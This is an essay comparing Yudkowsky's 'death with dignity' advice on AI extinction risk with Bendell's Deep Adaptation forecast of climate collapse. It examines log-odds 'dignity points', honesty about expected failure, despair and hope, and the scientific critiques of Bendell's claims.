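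Soon after the post appeared, a commenter on LessWrong objected that maximising average log odds would violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. In the commenter's example, a lottery gives humanity an even chance of ending up with either a 0.1 or a 1 per cent probability of survival. The overall probability is 0.55 per cent, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5 per cent. But if people calculate the log odds for each possible result and then average them, the lottery scores only as well as a guaranteed 0.32 per cent. Whether they prefer the lottery to the guaranteed 0.5 per cent therefore depends on whether they calculate the log odds before or after the lottery is resolved, although its overall chance of survival is the same.

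The same commenter noticed that people who scored themselves this way might avoid finding out how bad things were, which would conflict with the post's advice to face reality. Learning which of the two probabilities was true would, on average, lower their score without making anyone less safe.

Another commenter said that averaging bits would remove a reason to favour projects that would help if the pessimists are wrong and humanity is near the middle of the curve. Effort accomplishes more there, so favouring those projects makes sense if the goal is survival. The commenter did not find log odds compelling, and suspected they were a way of justifying alignment research to people who thought it had almost no chance.

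Yudkowsky defined dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, but he didn't explain how to combine conflicting views about those odds. The objection refutes the measure only if people average the log odds across those views. The commenter Vaniver added that people don't have to value the unit they measure in. Someone may count their wealth in dollars without caring equally about every dollar.

### Why Yudkowsky and some of his critics kept the measure

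In his reply, Yudkowsky agreed that survival is what matters in the end. "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities," he wrote, and he recommended pursuing dignity only in the short term. He compared this to gambling, where someone who expects to place many more bets should stake only part of their money each time. They should refuse a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything if it comes with a 49 per cent chance of bankruptcy, because losing would leave them nothing to bet with. Likewise, people at the bottom of the curve should seek small gains that build on one another.

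Yudkowsky said the advice applied only if people expected further chances to improve the log odds and did not expect a chance to add a large amount of probability all at once. It would no longer apply once they were out of the "basement".

These conditions are reasonable, but they limit the measure to people nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. Project B gives the researcher with 10 per cent credence in the hopeful view a chance at a lump of probability, and the researcher should take it. Yudkowsky's other reasons for distrusting plans that rest on a hopeful assumption mostly concern self-deception and do not come from the gambling comparison.

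After this exchange, the commenter who had called the measure incoherent accepted it as a rule of thumb. Some puzzle-solving programs are similarly built to reduce the number of broken rules a little at a time, although only a solution that breaks none is useful. Another reader thought the explanation belonged in the post itself. Including it would have helped, since the post presents log odds as a definition of dignity, not as a short-term substitute for survival.

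Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose schemes Yudkowsky had dismissed in the post as having "no chance of working", gave a different reason for keeping the measure. He disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims and disliked most of his wording, but thought bits would help people with different forecasts talk to one another. He imagined a breakthrough on a problem that both men considered important. It might lower his own estimate of the risk of disaster from 20 to 10 per cent, and he supposed that Yudkowsky's might fall from 99 to 98 per cent. The change is ten times larger for Christiano in percentage points, but in bits it is worth about 1.2 to him and 1.0 to Yudkowsky. They therefore roughly agree about the value of the research and disagree about how much danger remains.

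Another comment made the same point with a combination lock whose number of dials nobody knows. Finding one digit provides log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits of information. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials then expects to need another 6.6 bits, and someone who thinks it has ten expects to need almost 30, but both can agree on how much the first digit helped.

How well counting in bits works for AI depends on whether research shifts everyone's odds by a similar factor. One commenter offered a model in which it does. In this model, alignment research has to reach some unknown standard, and uncertainty about the quality it will reach follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat fatter tails than the normal one. Each unit of improvement then adds the same number of bits wherever the standard lies. With a normal distribution, the same improvement would add more bits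 for a pessimist than for someone who thought the odds were even. People may also disagree about whether a piece of research helps at all, as they would over Projects A and B, and counting in bits will not resolve that disagreement.

Christiano's argument therefore supports using bits when several people compare estimates, but it doesn't address the objection to one person averaging bits across several possibilities.

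Five months before Yudkowsky's post, *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) had considered using the log odds of extinction to measure work on reducing the risk. If extinction is unlikely and would require several defences to fail, its log odds are roughly the sum of the logarithms of the defences' separate probabilities of failure. That could help people decide which defence to strengthen. The author wanted a scale on which each step would be worth the same amount of resources, but was not sure that log odds provided one. The earlier table gives good reason for doubt, because a one-bit improvement adds 167 times as much to the probability of survival at 50 per cent as it does at 0.1 per cent. Someone who cares about survival should be willing to devote far more resources to the improvement at 50 per cent.

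Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about threats to humanity, had already proposed a simpler rule, "maxipok": maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. One reader asked whether pursuing dignity points would ever lead to different choices. Another read the post as maxipok plus advice for bad situations. If no available plan can succeed on its own, people can still do things that would help a better plan if one appeared. For example, electing a president who understood the problem would not solve it, but would make a letter from a future Einstein more likely to have an effect. On this reading, the goal is still survival, and log odds help people notice progress towards it. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish also accepts the aim of maximising log odds, but finds the slogan "death with dignity" demotivating.

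### How hard to keep fighting

Yudkowsky expected his planet to die, regretted it, and thought it beneath his dignity to pretend otherwise. He wrote that "if you fight marginally longer, you die with marginally more dignity," provided you do not deceive yourself about the likely result.

Yudkowsky had worked hardest when survival looked closer to 50 per cent. He said he had "borrowed against my future" to do it and had burned himself out to some degree, but he did not regret this. By April 2022 he was taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard, and he felt he had earned enough dignity to be kind to himself.

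Yudkowsky explained that nobody can fight at full strength all the time, and that effort matters more when the success curve is steeper. This is true of survival, because one bit adds more percentage points near the middle. But one bit adds as much dignity at the bottom as in the middle, so dignity alone would have given him no reason to work harder at 50 per cent. He decided how to spend his own energy based on the chance of survival. By his reasoning, the people most likely to need dignity points have the least reason to exhaust themselves.

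People who place humanity higher up the curve have less need for a special unit like dignity. *Success without dignity* argues that events could still go many different ways, and that extra effort is most valuable when they can. It agrees with Yudkowsky about the shape of the curve but disagrees about where humanity stands on it.

Some readers asked why anyone should continue at all. One suggested that a person who thought the work futile would show more dignity by getting something else out of the remaining time. Bensinger replied that the long-term future was so valuable that even a 1 in 100 chance, a number he had made up, would be far too high to justify giving up. But he conceded that hard work would not be worthwhile if it only multiplied an unimaginably small chance by five. Such an improvement would still count as 2.3 bits, or more than two dignity points. People can therefore use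 points to compare two projects, but to decide whether either is worth a life's work, they also need to know the actual probability and have some idea of what is at stake.

Another commenter, who had worked through similar reasoning about values, doubted that people weigh the far future so heavily. The commenter would not accept a year of torture to improve the far future's prospects by an astronomically small amount, and might have given up alignment research if convinced by Yudkowsky's apparent forecast. Bensinger said he would accept the year of torture to create ten planets of thriving civilisations. They disagreed about values, so a different way of counting odds could not have settled the disagreement.

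For people who did want to continue, Bensinger suggested several kinds of work. They could try new approaches to alignment, especially ways of making AI systems easier to understand, or help other researchers think more clearly about the problem. They could consider in advance what good news might arrive and how they would use it. He also wanted teams already skilled at running large machine-learning experiments to be ready if someone found a promising method. He thought people could also help indirectly, such as by recruiting physicists who might see the problem differently.

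### How much of it was an April Fools' joke

In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed, Bensinger also said that the post's only jokes were the closing exchange about April Fools' Day and the title. He thought it inherently comical for an organisation to announce a "death with dignity" strategy, and pointed out that neither a forecast nor a way of thinking about it is a strategy.

The rest was sincere, both the forecast and the advice. Yudkowsky found it motivating to count small improvements in the odds, and he recommended the habit to others who shared his pessimism.

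The date and the jokes still confused people. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a midwinter gathering, retells the passage about log odds, but its speaker does not know how seriously to take something posted on 1 April. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* instead treats the forecast as real. Its author had long doubted Yudkowsky's record of predictions and decided to criticise it publicly because of the post.

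"Death with dignity" was never MIRI's strategy. Bensinger wrote that MIRI had not given up on reducing the danger from AI and did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's forecast or his way of staying motivated. They could choose their own research without approval from Yudkowsky or Soares. Only five had replied when Bensinger surveyed them a year earlier, and they put the risk at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. One dignity point would raise the most hopeful respondent's estimate of survival by about 17 percentage points and the least hopeful's by about 2.

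The title was partly true, because the people with the most influence over MIRI's research decisions thought success very unlikely and planned accordingly. Bensinger said this was not much of a change. In 2014 Soares had reportedly put the chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5 per cent. The spirit of cooperation at a conference in Puerto Rico made him more hopeful for a time, but he grew less hopeful again as the politics worsened. By 2022 he and Yudkowsky were gloomier still and less sure what to do. They had also come to think that humanity's chances would improve if people discussed the problem more candidly, and Bensinger guessed that this was one reason for the post.

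Bensinger acknowledged that MIRI was overdue to publish its actual strategy. MIRI did so in 2024, describing a shift to policy and public communication, with the communication mainly meant to support the policy work.

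## Why both stances say people should admit that they expect to fail

Yudkowsky's dignity points and Bendell's four questions are useful only to people who admit that they expect to fail. Both men thought most of their colleagues had not admitted it. They suspected that many stayed hopeful, whatever the evidence showed, because they needed hope to keep working. Bendell thought admitting it would free people to find other purposes, while Yudkowsky thought it would keep them ready for a stroke of luck.

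### Why Bendell thinks environmentalists reject collapse

Many people had told Bendell that it could not be too late to stop climate change, because otherwise nobody would find the energy to keep trying. He thought they were rejecting a possible fact so they could keep trying. He attributed this to identity, since people who respect themselves for serving the public good find it hard to accept that their work may not succeed.

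Bendell took two kinds of denial from the British philosopher John Foster, who had built on the work of the sociologist Stanley Cohen. In interpretative denial, people accept the facts but read them in a way that feels safer. For example, a manager at a food company might agree that harvests are at risk but trust the market to supply hardier seeds. In implicative denial, people also see the troubling implications, but keep busy with activities that do not follow from them. Another manager might expect no such seeds and go back to redesigning the packaging. Foster thought the environmental movement was full of implicative denial, and his examples included signing online petitions and giving up flying.

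Bendell gave three explanations for denial among professionals. First, scientists are cautious, and one study he cited found that climate researchers routinely underestimate impacts by "erring on the side of least drama". Second, people who fear death defend their culture's values when reminded of death, and those who have spent years rising within a system find it easier to imagine reforming it than losing it. Third, no charity, company or political party gains by telling its members, customers or voters that society will collapse.

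These pressures are good reasons to check what environmental professionals say about the future. But they would exist even if collapse were not coming, so they cannot show that the professionals are wrong. The manager who trusts the market is in denial only if the seeds do not arrive, so Bendell's diagnosis assumes that his forecast is right.

He later extended the diagnosis to his critics. In *Psychological insights on discussing societal disruption and collapse*, Bendell (2021) suggested that some of them were practising "experiential avoidance", a psychologist's term for evading painful feelings. One of his examples was a 2020 paper by William Lamb and colleagues that criticised "doomism", the presentation of catastrophe as unavoidable. He made some fair objections to its method, including that its only example of doomism was a magazine article. But his evidence about the researchers'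 feelings was that their paper didn't mention any, which is true of nearly all scientific papers.

Foster made the same charge against Bendell in 2021, writing that people in Deep Adaptation "need never really confront the utter futility" of pursuing liberty, justice and compassion in a breaking world. Bendell had already questioned himself. In a 2018 post, he listed some twenty ways people respond once they accept collapse, from learning first aid to deliberately going back to living in denial, and asked whether his own response was "actually just another form of denial". In *The ideology of e-s-c-a-p-e*, Belshaw quotes a later chapter in which Bendell criticises "surety", the habit of defining everything "so I feel calmer". Being certain of collapse can be calming in this way too. In Facebook groups devoted to imminent human extinction, Bendell had seen members disparage doubters as weak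 and deluded, and he guessed that some people find a story that is certain easier to believe than one that is uncertain.

### Whether the public needs protection from bad news

In 2017 *New York* magazine published an article by David Wallace-Wells describing what extreme warming could do to people. The climate scientist Michael Mann warned against presenting the problem as unsolvable. The sociologist Daniel Aldana Cohen called the article "climate disaster porn", and the journalist Alex Steffen wrote that giving "unsupported readers" the dire truth produces fear rather than action.

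Bendell saw these reactions as paternalistic. He thought environmental experts were trying to manage the public instead of joining with it against an economic system that pushes people into harming the environment. He also doubted that the public was as unaware of the danger as the experts supposed. In a 2017 survey of more than 8,000 people in eight countries, 48 per cent strongly agreed that climate change was a global catastrophic risk and another 36 per cent tended to agree. He concluded that the experts' wish to protect the public might be "a narcissistic delusion".

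The survey is good evidence that most people had already heard alarming news about the climate. It is weaker evidence that they were ready for Bendell's forecast, because someone can believe in a catastrophic risk and still expect governments to avert it. The charge of paternalism also doesn't settle whether bleak news discourages people, which researchers can test. Bendell noted that his opponents cited no theory or evidence for their claim that it does.

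### Despair and radical hope

Steffen also wrote that despair is never helpful. Bendell replied that many religious and philosophical traditions give despair a place, and that people sometimes come through it with a new sense of who they are. He had asked his mature students to consider collapse as inevitable, and reported that they became less concerned with conforming and more creative about what to do next. But these students had a teacher and one another to help them, and Bendell did not compare them with students who heard a more hopeful forecast.

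*People need hope, Jem* (Bendell, 2019) distinguished several kinds of hope. People with "passive hope" assume that someone else will fix things. People with "magical hope" insist that "we can fix this", and so make it taboo to discuss what to do if we can't. Other writers had recommended "active hope", in which people face reality and then work for what they believe in. Bendell thought this could still keep people from asking whether the work would succeed. He preferred "radical hope", which rests on people's deeper values and which they choose after they stop denying what is happening.

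The phrase comes from *Radical Hope* by the American philosopher Jonathan Lear, a study of Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow. According to a review in *The Christian Century*, Crow life centred on hunting and war until white settlers took over what is now southeastern Montana and northern Wyoming. In 1927 Plenty Coups spoke freely to the interviewer Frank Linderman about the years before the mid-1880s, but would not talk about later years. He said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "After this nothing happened."

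Lear thought Plenty Coups was describing more than his own and his people's depression. The Crow had understood brave and worthwhile acts through their place in hunting and war. Once they could do neither, nothing they did could count as an event in the old sense. Yet Plenty Coups still hoped that something good could come. When he was nine, he had dreamed that the buffalo would disappear, and the dream helped his people imagine living on in some other way. Lear calls this hope radical because it aims at "a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand what it is". Bendell drew from the book the idea of "creative adaptation", a third choice besides freedom and death. The chiefs who took it tried to imagine what values their people would need on a reservation.

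The Crow example shows that people can find new reasons to live after losing the way of life that gave them their old ones, but it helps less in deciding when to give up a way of life. The Crow lost theirs because others took their land and the buffalo disappeared. Bendell acknowledged the injustice, writing that Indigenous peoples today deserve support in resisting such oppression so that they never have to discover radical hope in this way. Plenty Coups was also describing a loss that had already happened, whereas Bendell asks readers to accept one that is only forecast. If the chiefs had abandoned hunting because of a mistaken prophecy, their people would have suffered needlessly.

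### Why Yudkowsky rejects convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky's case for honesty begins with an imaginary questioner who has a clever scheme for saving the world, despite strong arguments that it will fail. The questioner asks whether to act as if those arguments are wrong, since everyone will die anyway if they are right. Yudkowsky says no, because he thinks people who do this have left an uncomfortable world for an imaginary one that is easier to save.

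The questioner's reasoning is partly sound. Suppose a scheme would raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, but only if an assumption that has a 30 per cent chance of being true is correct. The scheme then adds 3 points on average, and a person can honestly choose it over one that is certain to add 2. The mistake is to treat the assumption as true, which would lead someone to value the scheme at 10 points and prefer it to one that is certain to add 4.

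Yudkowsky's main practical objection is that people rarely stop at one assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. The table shows the effect of adding assumptions when each has an independent 30 per cent chance of being true.

| Number of assumptions | Chance that all are true | Real value of a scheme that adds 10 points if all are true |
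|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3 points |
| 2 | 9% | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.27 points |
| 4 | 0.81% | 0.08 points |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.02 points |

After five assumptions, the person is planning for a world with a probability of about 0.2 per cent. The probability falls more slowly if the assumptions tend to be true together. If each one after the first has a 60 per cent chance when the earlier ones hold, the probability of all five is 3.9 per cent, and a scheme that appears to add 10 percentage points adds about 0.4. Yudkowsky wrote that if it were ever justified to risk everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do so "exactly" once, and that most people who reason this way do not keep count.

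Yudkowsky also thought people overrate schemes that nobody can fully test. He wrote that a scheme that seems at first to have a 40 per cent chance of working really has a 0 per cent chance, and that even one that seemed certain to him might have about a 50 per cent chance. He gave no data for these figures. He added that desperate schemes usually do harm, because people who dismiss objections with "we're all doomed anyway" design them badly and take money and talent away from more realistic work.

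Yudkowsky preferred to face the likely outcome and prepare for a "miracle" because he thought this made humanity more likely to survive. That is a guess, and a single lucky gamble might save humanity too. But the argument against compounding assumptions holds even if he guessed wrong, because it relies only on the multiplication in the table, which applies to both optimists and pessimists.

### Why he would not lie to keep people's spirits up

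The questioner next proposes deceiving others, by keeping the public calm so that people don't interfere and by telling supporters that there is plenty of hope so that they give money. Yudkowsky replies that the words of good people carry information only because good people do not lie. If hope did appear, those who had lied would need others to understand the real situation and act together, but nobody would have a reason to believe them. Suppose a company's safety team has assured the board for years that everything is under control, and then discovers a method that would work if the company paused for six months. Given those assurances, the board would have little reason to accept that a pause was necessary.

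Bendell also put honesty first in a list of seven reasons for discussing collapse in public, but he was thinking mainly of people who already expect it privately. In his experience they feel isolated, and speaking openly lets them help one another cope, which was his second reason. Yudkowsky cared more about whether people could trust what others said when they needed to cooperate.

Yudkowsky did not apply his rule consistently. He said he had tried for some time to avoid causing panic, that this had not particularly worked, and that people should now talk plainly. But he also offered the April Fools' excuse as "an easy line of retreat" for those who might panic. He expected people who trusted reassuring experts to be happier, more productive and less disruptive if they kept trusting them. He was sorting readers by whether he thought they could handle the news, as Bendell had accused environmentalists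 of doing.

### Whether acceptance restrains panic

Both men argued that acceptance makes frightened people less likely to turn to extreme measures in response to their forecasts. In January 2019 Bendell reported that some people who said his paper had woken them up now wanted to stop collapse by any means, however draconian. He feared what people would do if they could not bear the thought of failure, so he added the question about reconciliation. Without this inner work, he wrote, "we risk tearing each other apart".

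In 2021 Bendell suggested that people who cannot face their own fear hold more tightly to their group's values, see outsiders as less than fully human, and support leaders who promise to punish them. He thought that talking about death and grief without judging one another would probably make this less likely. He cited research for separate steps in this argument, such as a study in which thinking about death increased giving to environmental causes, but no study that followed people from accepting collapse to rejecting authoritarian politics.

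Yudkowsky argued from consequences. Someone who thinks the world is ending may conclude that the stakes justify anything. He compared this to robbing a bank to give the money to the poor, where the robber may count the people helped but forget the insurance costs, the chance of arrest and the damage to everyone's trust. He advised people who don't notice such effects unprompted to follow their ordinary sense of right and wrong instead of calculating consequences. He also saw no point in giving up one's ethics for an act that wouldn't save the world anyway.

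This restraint is conditional, because Yudkowsky said he would do nothing extreme and unethical "unless it would really actually save the world", and he believed no such act existed. A follower who thought they had found one would have no reason left to hold back. Yudkowsky conceded that some of his self-described fans might not be safe to be around, and said he had failed to teach them what he knew.

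They also gave different advice about grief. Bendell wanted people to share it in groups, because he thought suppressed feelings come out as aggression. Yudkowsky told people to break down in private or with a trusted friend. He thought that if people who believed the forecast could not control themselves in public, others would associate the forecast with foolishness, and it would be harder to act if hope appeared.

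*Ethical implications of anticipating and witnessing societal collapse* (Leighton and Bendell, 2022) reports on an online seminar about how people behave once they expect collapse. Bendell and Jonathan Leighton, who leads an organisation devoted to preventing intense suffering, held it in June 2021 for signatories of a public warning about collapse and others who worked on the subject. Twenty people, mostly white, Western and middle class, contributed in small groups or in writing. Many said that expecting collapse had drawn them towards solidarity and service, and one had given up hopes of a family and risked prison for her activism. Others feared that they would become more selfish when their own safety was at stake.

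Nearly all of them wanted the public to know about the risk of collapse, but some worried about the effects. A member of Extinction Rebellion asked whether telling people might cause "panic and regression". A researcher on right-wing movements warned that fascists love the idea of collapse because they associate it with seizing power. Another participant expected some people to decide that if everything is ending, they may as well live selfishly. When one speaker contrasted acting from fear with acting from love, another objected that people fear collapse because they love their families, and that anyone who is never afraid is not paying attention.

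One participant argued that the few who could see collapse coming should take power by revolutionary means, although this would be undemocratic by current standards. Leighton and Bendell rejected the proposal, writing that nobody would have authorised such a group or be able to check its power, and that totalitarian leaders who claimed to know what was best have repeatedly committed atrocities. They distrusted any argument that necessity requires people to drop long-held values, because an elite could use it to justify whatever it wanted. They therefore wanted citizens to take a larger part in decisions during a crisis, and insisted that compassion, freedom and fairness should not be abandoned.

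They were also wary of longtermism, a view that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future, because its supporters might sacrifice people alive today for those future people. Bensinger had used longtermist reasoning to defend work on AI alignment, citing the enormous value of the long-term future.

We cannot infer how the public would react from the twenty participants, because nearly all of them already cared deeply about other people. But the proposal to seize power matters, because it came from someone who had thought about collapse at length, took it very seriously, and still concluded that the danger justified extreme action. Unlike that person, the others held on to other commitments, such as to democracy. Acceptance may reduce the pressure to act rashly, but people also need a separate reason not to sacrifice others.

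### A story to live with or a question of fact

Bendell and Yudkowsky disagree most about how to arrive at a forecast. By his own account, Bendell had "chosen to interpret" the evidence as inevitable collapse, much as other people choose a story to live with. In his letter to the journal that rejected his paper, he said it was time to "fully accept my truth as I see it". Two weeks later he explained that he was trying to reconcile himself to seeing collapse in the West within ten years, but said this was "not a prediction"; it was a thought experiment to find out what he would value if he had ten years to live.

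Yudkowsky allows no such choice, because he wants readers to consider only what is true. A summary of *Rationality*, a collection of his earlier essays, similarly states that emotions should not change people's beliefs about events that do not depend on those emotions. By this standard, Bendell's thought experiment is acceptable because he labelled it as one, but choosing to interpret the evidence as showing that collapse is inevitable is acceptable only if the evidence supports that reading better than the alternatives.

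Bendell is probably right about how people behave, and his observation doesn't conflict with Yudkowsky's rule. A person who knows that stories influence belief has more reason to check a favourite story against the evidence. Bendell used the observation to explain why others avoid the subject and to be open about his own position, but he did not make that check in the paper.

Yudkowsky's warning about compounding assumptions also applies to gloomy forecasts. Bendell's forecast requires harvests to fail, trade and governments to break down as a result, and societies not to adjust in time. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, all three would have a 34 per cent chance of happening. Yudkowsky would say that AI is the opposite case, because humanity survives only if several things go right, so the optimists are the ones compounding assumptions. Many critics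 disagree. An honest forecaster has to work out which outcome requires more things to happen together, and can't do that by asking which outcome is more painful to believe.

### Failure with and without survivors

Bendell compared people who demand hope to visitors who tell a dying patient not to give up, which can become cruel if it keeps the patient from discovering what matters after acceptance. He thought that "our way of life" had a terminal diagnosis, not humanity itself. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a patient's death, a society's collapse leaves survivors who need food, medicine and neighbours they can trust. Bendell and Read therefore hoped that their 2021 book would help soften the harm of collapses.

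Bendell expects some people to survive, so he can ask people to change their goal. Someone who practises relinquishment stops trying to preserve the present way of life and tries to help people live decently without it. In January 2019 Bendell went further and mused about whether people, in their hearts, want to love more than they want civilisation or even the human race to continue. He also said people should do what they could because it was the right way to live, "not because it will work".

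Extinction would leave nobody to adapt, nothing to restore, no later community in which to make peace, and no future good of the kind Plenty Coups hoped for. Yet Yudkowsky kept survival as the goal and changed only the measure of progress. Accepting the forecast was not meant to change his values, or "utility function", which he wrote "isn't up for grabs".

Because of this difference, Bendell's advice depends more on his forecast than Yudkowsky's does, so Bendell has more need to show that his forecast is right. If it is wrong, people who change their goal because they expect collapse may give up things they could have kept. Pursuing dignity in Yudkowsky's sense still means trying to prevent extinction, so much of that work would remain useful if the danger were smaller than he thinks. People could still choose badly, for example by neglecting a plan that works only in a less dangerous world.

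### Whether honesty makes the forecast more credible

Speaking openly had some drawbacks for both men. Bendell called his paper "the perfect lose-lose" for his career, because it would not help him if he was wrong and he would have no career if he was right. Readers can reasonably take this as a sign of sincerity, though sincerity is weak evidence that he was right.

Suppose someone puts the chance of collapse at 10 per cent, then hears an honest researcher predict it. If the researcher would predict collapse 80 per cent of the time when it was coming and 40 per cent of the time when it was not, the listener should double the odds, which raises the estimate to about 18 per cent. If the researcher would predict it 80 per cent of the time in either case, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. The researcher is equally honest in both examples, but the prediction is informative only in the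 first, where the researcher can distinguish the two futures better than chance.

The listener therefore has to look at the researcher's record and reasons. Honesty can weaken a forecast as easily as support it. Bendell was more candid in 2020, when he wrote that he had not proved collapse to be inevitable, than he had been in 2018, and his admission gave readers less reason to be certain. Yudkowsky's "0%" was less candid about uncertainty than a range of small probabilities would have been. People who think that society will probably hold together, or that humanity will probably survive AI, should say so just as openly.

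## The charge that Deep Adaptation is defeatist

Climate scientists and activists examined Bendell's reasons, and many rejected them. Some said the science does not show that collapse is inevitable. Others said that believing collapse is inevitable weakens the fight to cut emissions, or that preparing for it neglects justice and politics. These objections need separate answers, because a false forecast might still spur people to act, a correct one might leave them apathetic, and either might lead comfortable people to look after only themselves.

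The most detailed critique came from three members of Extinction Rebellion or other climate movements: Thomas Nicholas, a doctoral student in plasma physics; Galen Hall, who researched climate and development at Brown University; and Colleen Schmidt, a recent Columbia graduate who had studied plant ecology. The British website openDemocracy published their essay on 14 July 2020, and Scientists' Warning also carried it. They agreed with Bendell that the emergency was unprecedented and that governments were responding far too slowly. They thought some form of collapse was plausible without enormous efforts to cut emissions, and that the danger justified mass nonviolent disruption. They also accepted the need to adapt, because even cuts that met the 1.5°C target would leave about a metre of sea-level rise over the next few hundred years. But they denied that anyone could show collapse was inevitable.

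### Whether the science supports inevitability

Nicholas, Hall and Colleen Schmidt calculated that Peter Wadhams's estimate of the warming from an ice-free Arctic summer amounts to about 0.4°C. They contrasted this with a research summary by David Armstrong McKay, who studies climate tipping points and put the effect of ice-free summers at about 0.15°C. Warming of about 0.4°C would require the Arctic to lose its ice all year round. Wadhams had also predicted ice-free summers by 2018, which did not happen.

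In his line-by-line annotations on their essay, Bendell admitted the mistake about summer and year-round ice, and corrected it in the 2020 edition. He added that one ice-free summer makes others more likely, until no ice is left in any season. He also protested that he had never given a date for the first ice-free summer. That is a weak defence, because his paper cites Wadhams as expecting one "in the next few years".

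Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, had already told Bendell that Wadhams's forecast was not credible. He said Wadhams had been repeating it for a decade based on an exponential fit, which extends a curve through past measurements without modelling what causes the change. In a February 2020 reply, Bendell defended the method because it starts from observations. Nicholas and his co-authors explain that observations alone are not enough, because someone who extended a newborn's growth curve would expect an 80-year-old to be 100 feet tall.

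They made a similar case about methane, estimating that fossil fuels release around 100 million tons of it a year, while Arctic permafrost and frozen seabed deposits release between 2 and 10 million. Microbes consume much of the seabed methane before it reaches the air. Gavin Schmidt added that the permafrost under the East Siberian Sea has been thawing since the sea flooded it 7,000 to 8,000 years ago, so the thaw is not evidence of a response to recent warming. Bendell replied that he had never concluded that a large release was under way, only that scientists disagreed and the risk was too grave to ignore. This is a fair account of what he wrote, but an unsettled risk does not justify calling collapse inevitable.

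Bendell also denied that his forecast depended on ice and methane. He had social and economic systems in mind as well, and he agreed that he should have defined collapse and explained how it would happen. He said that asking a climate scientist how society will fare is like asking an engineer who made one part of your oven how your dinner party will go. This comparison weakens his own case as much as his critics', because he had told the journal's editor that everything else in the paper followed from its summary of the science.

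Gavin Schmidt also commented on many smaller points. Bendell decided they called for two corrections and two clarifications, none of which changed his conclusions. The table shows what happened to five of the disputed claims.

| Claim in the 2018 paper | Gavin Schmidt's comment | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Rising seas will cause significant problems for billions of people in coastal zones | About 100 million people live within a metre of high tide | "Hundreds of millions" of people |
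| Carbon dioxide already in the air should warm the world by over 5°C | "Nonsense" | Bendell removed the claim |
| Most climate models ignored methane | Methane has been standard in models for many years | Models ignored it before 2005 and have underestimated it since |
| More energy in the atmosphere makes the weather more volatile | "Urban myth" | Faster warming at the poles disturbs the weather |
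| Yields of China's main cereals will fall by 18 to 45 per cent by 2100 | True only if farmers do not adapt | No change |

Bendell replied that harvest losses might be smaller than projected but might also be larger, since markets can turn a poor harvest into a severe shortage. He then kept the figures without mentioning the assumption behind them. The agricultural scientist Ted Lefroy, in *A doomscrollers guide to climate hyperbole*, found a related problem with Bendell's statement that climate change had slowed the growth of yields by 1 to 2 per cent per decade. Lefroy wrote that yields of major crops had risen by 3 to 8 per cent per decade over the same period. Slower growth in yields is serious, but it is far from starvation in rich countries within ten years, and this gap weakens the forecast more than the errors about ice do.

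The critics also made mistakes. Nicholas, Hall and Colleen Schmidt wrote that Bendell seemed to take Guy McPherson's scenario of nuclear meltdowns seriously. Bendell had only reported it, and in October 2022 openDemocracy added a note saying that he had reached a different conclusion. Lefroy accused Bendell of treating speculation as fact, and quoted him as writing that we "have tipped into self-reinforcing and irreversible change". In the 2020 edition, Bendell wrote only that some tipping points "may have already tipped". But he was careless elsewhere in that edition, where he reported that two climate scientists gave humanity a 20 per cent chance of extinction this century, though in his annotations he gave their figure as 1 in 20.

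Bendell (2024), in *Staying Curious During Collapse*, counted 26 misrepresentations in the openDemocracy essay. He also noted that in the month it appeared, Nicholas signed a letter supporting a new nuclear power station and listed the UK Atomic Energy Authority as his affiliation. Bendell argued that the nuclear industry benefits when climate change looks manageable. Readers were entitled to know about the affiliation, but it has no bearing on how much an ice-free summer would warm the planet. Not all the critics had such ties. The writer Dougald Hine, whom Bendell had thanked in 2018 for encouraging him to write the paper, drew on the openDemocracy essay for a critical chapter in a 2023 book.

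Some climate scientists were more sympathetic. Will Steffen told the BBC's *The 'climate doomers' preparing for society to fall apart* in March 2020 that Bendell might be "ahead of the game". He saw a credible risk that 2°C of warming would set off a series of tipping points that people could not control. He could not be sure that Bendell was right, he said, but "we certainly can't rule it out". He therefore supported taking collapse seriously as a risk, as did Nicholas and his co-authors. They added that, in the study behind the idea of such a cascade, it was expected to take centuries or millennia.

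### What has happened to the disputed claims since

Bendell has a better record on the speed of warming. Gavin Schmidt showed him that climate models from 2000 had been nearly right about 2019, and Bendell agreed that they were only slightly too low. But in the 2020 edition he also cited researchers who thought the IPCC's estimate of a 17 per cent chance of passing 1.5°C by 2030 was too low. One study he cited projected that the world would pass 1.5°C around 2026 if a natural cycle in the Pacific turned warm. Grist reported that by 2026 the planet appeared to have done so, and that the damage was more widespread and severe than many scientists had anticipated.

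In 2024 Bendell wrote that such observations had shown analyses like his to be closer to reality than those of the climate science establishment. This claim is reasonable for the pace of change, but it does not hold for the two feedbacks his critics disputed. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC judged it very unlikely that frozen seabed methane would noticeably add to warming this century. It expected at least one practically ice-free Arctic September before 2050, decades later than Wadhams had expected. Grist also noted that countries had adopted clean energy fast enough to make the worst emissions scenario look unlikely.

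Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, told Grist that he saw no sign of an imminent collapse caused by climate change. By collapse he meant a massive and abrupt fall in population, like the one caused by the Black Death. Bendell now uses the word to mean a slow, irreversible decline, so the two could agree about the facts and disagree only about whether to call them collapse. In *Breaking Together*, Bendell predicted that industrial consumer lifestyles would probably have vanished from most countries by the end of this decade, but he told Grist that he wished he had not set a date.

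### Whether believing in collapse weakens the fight

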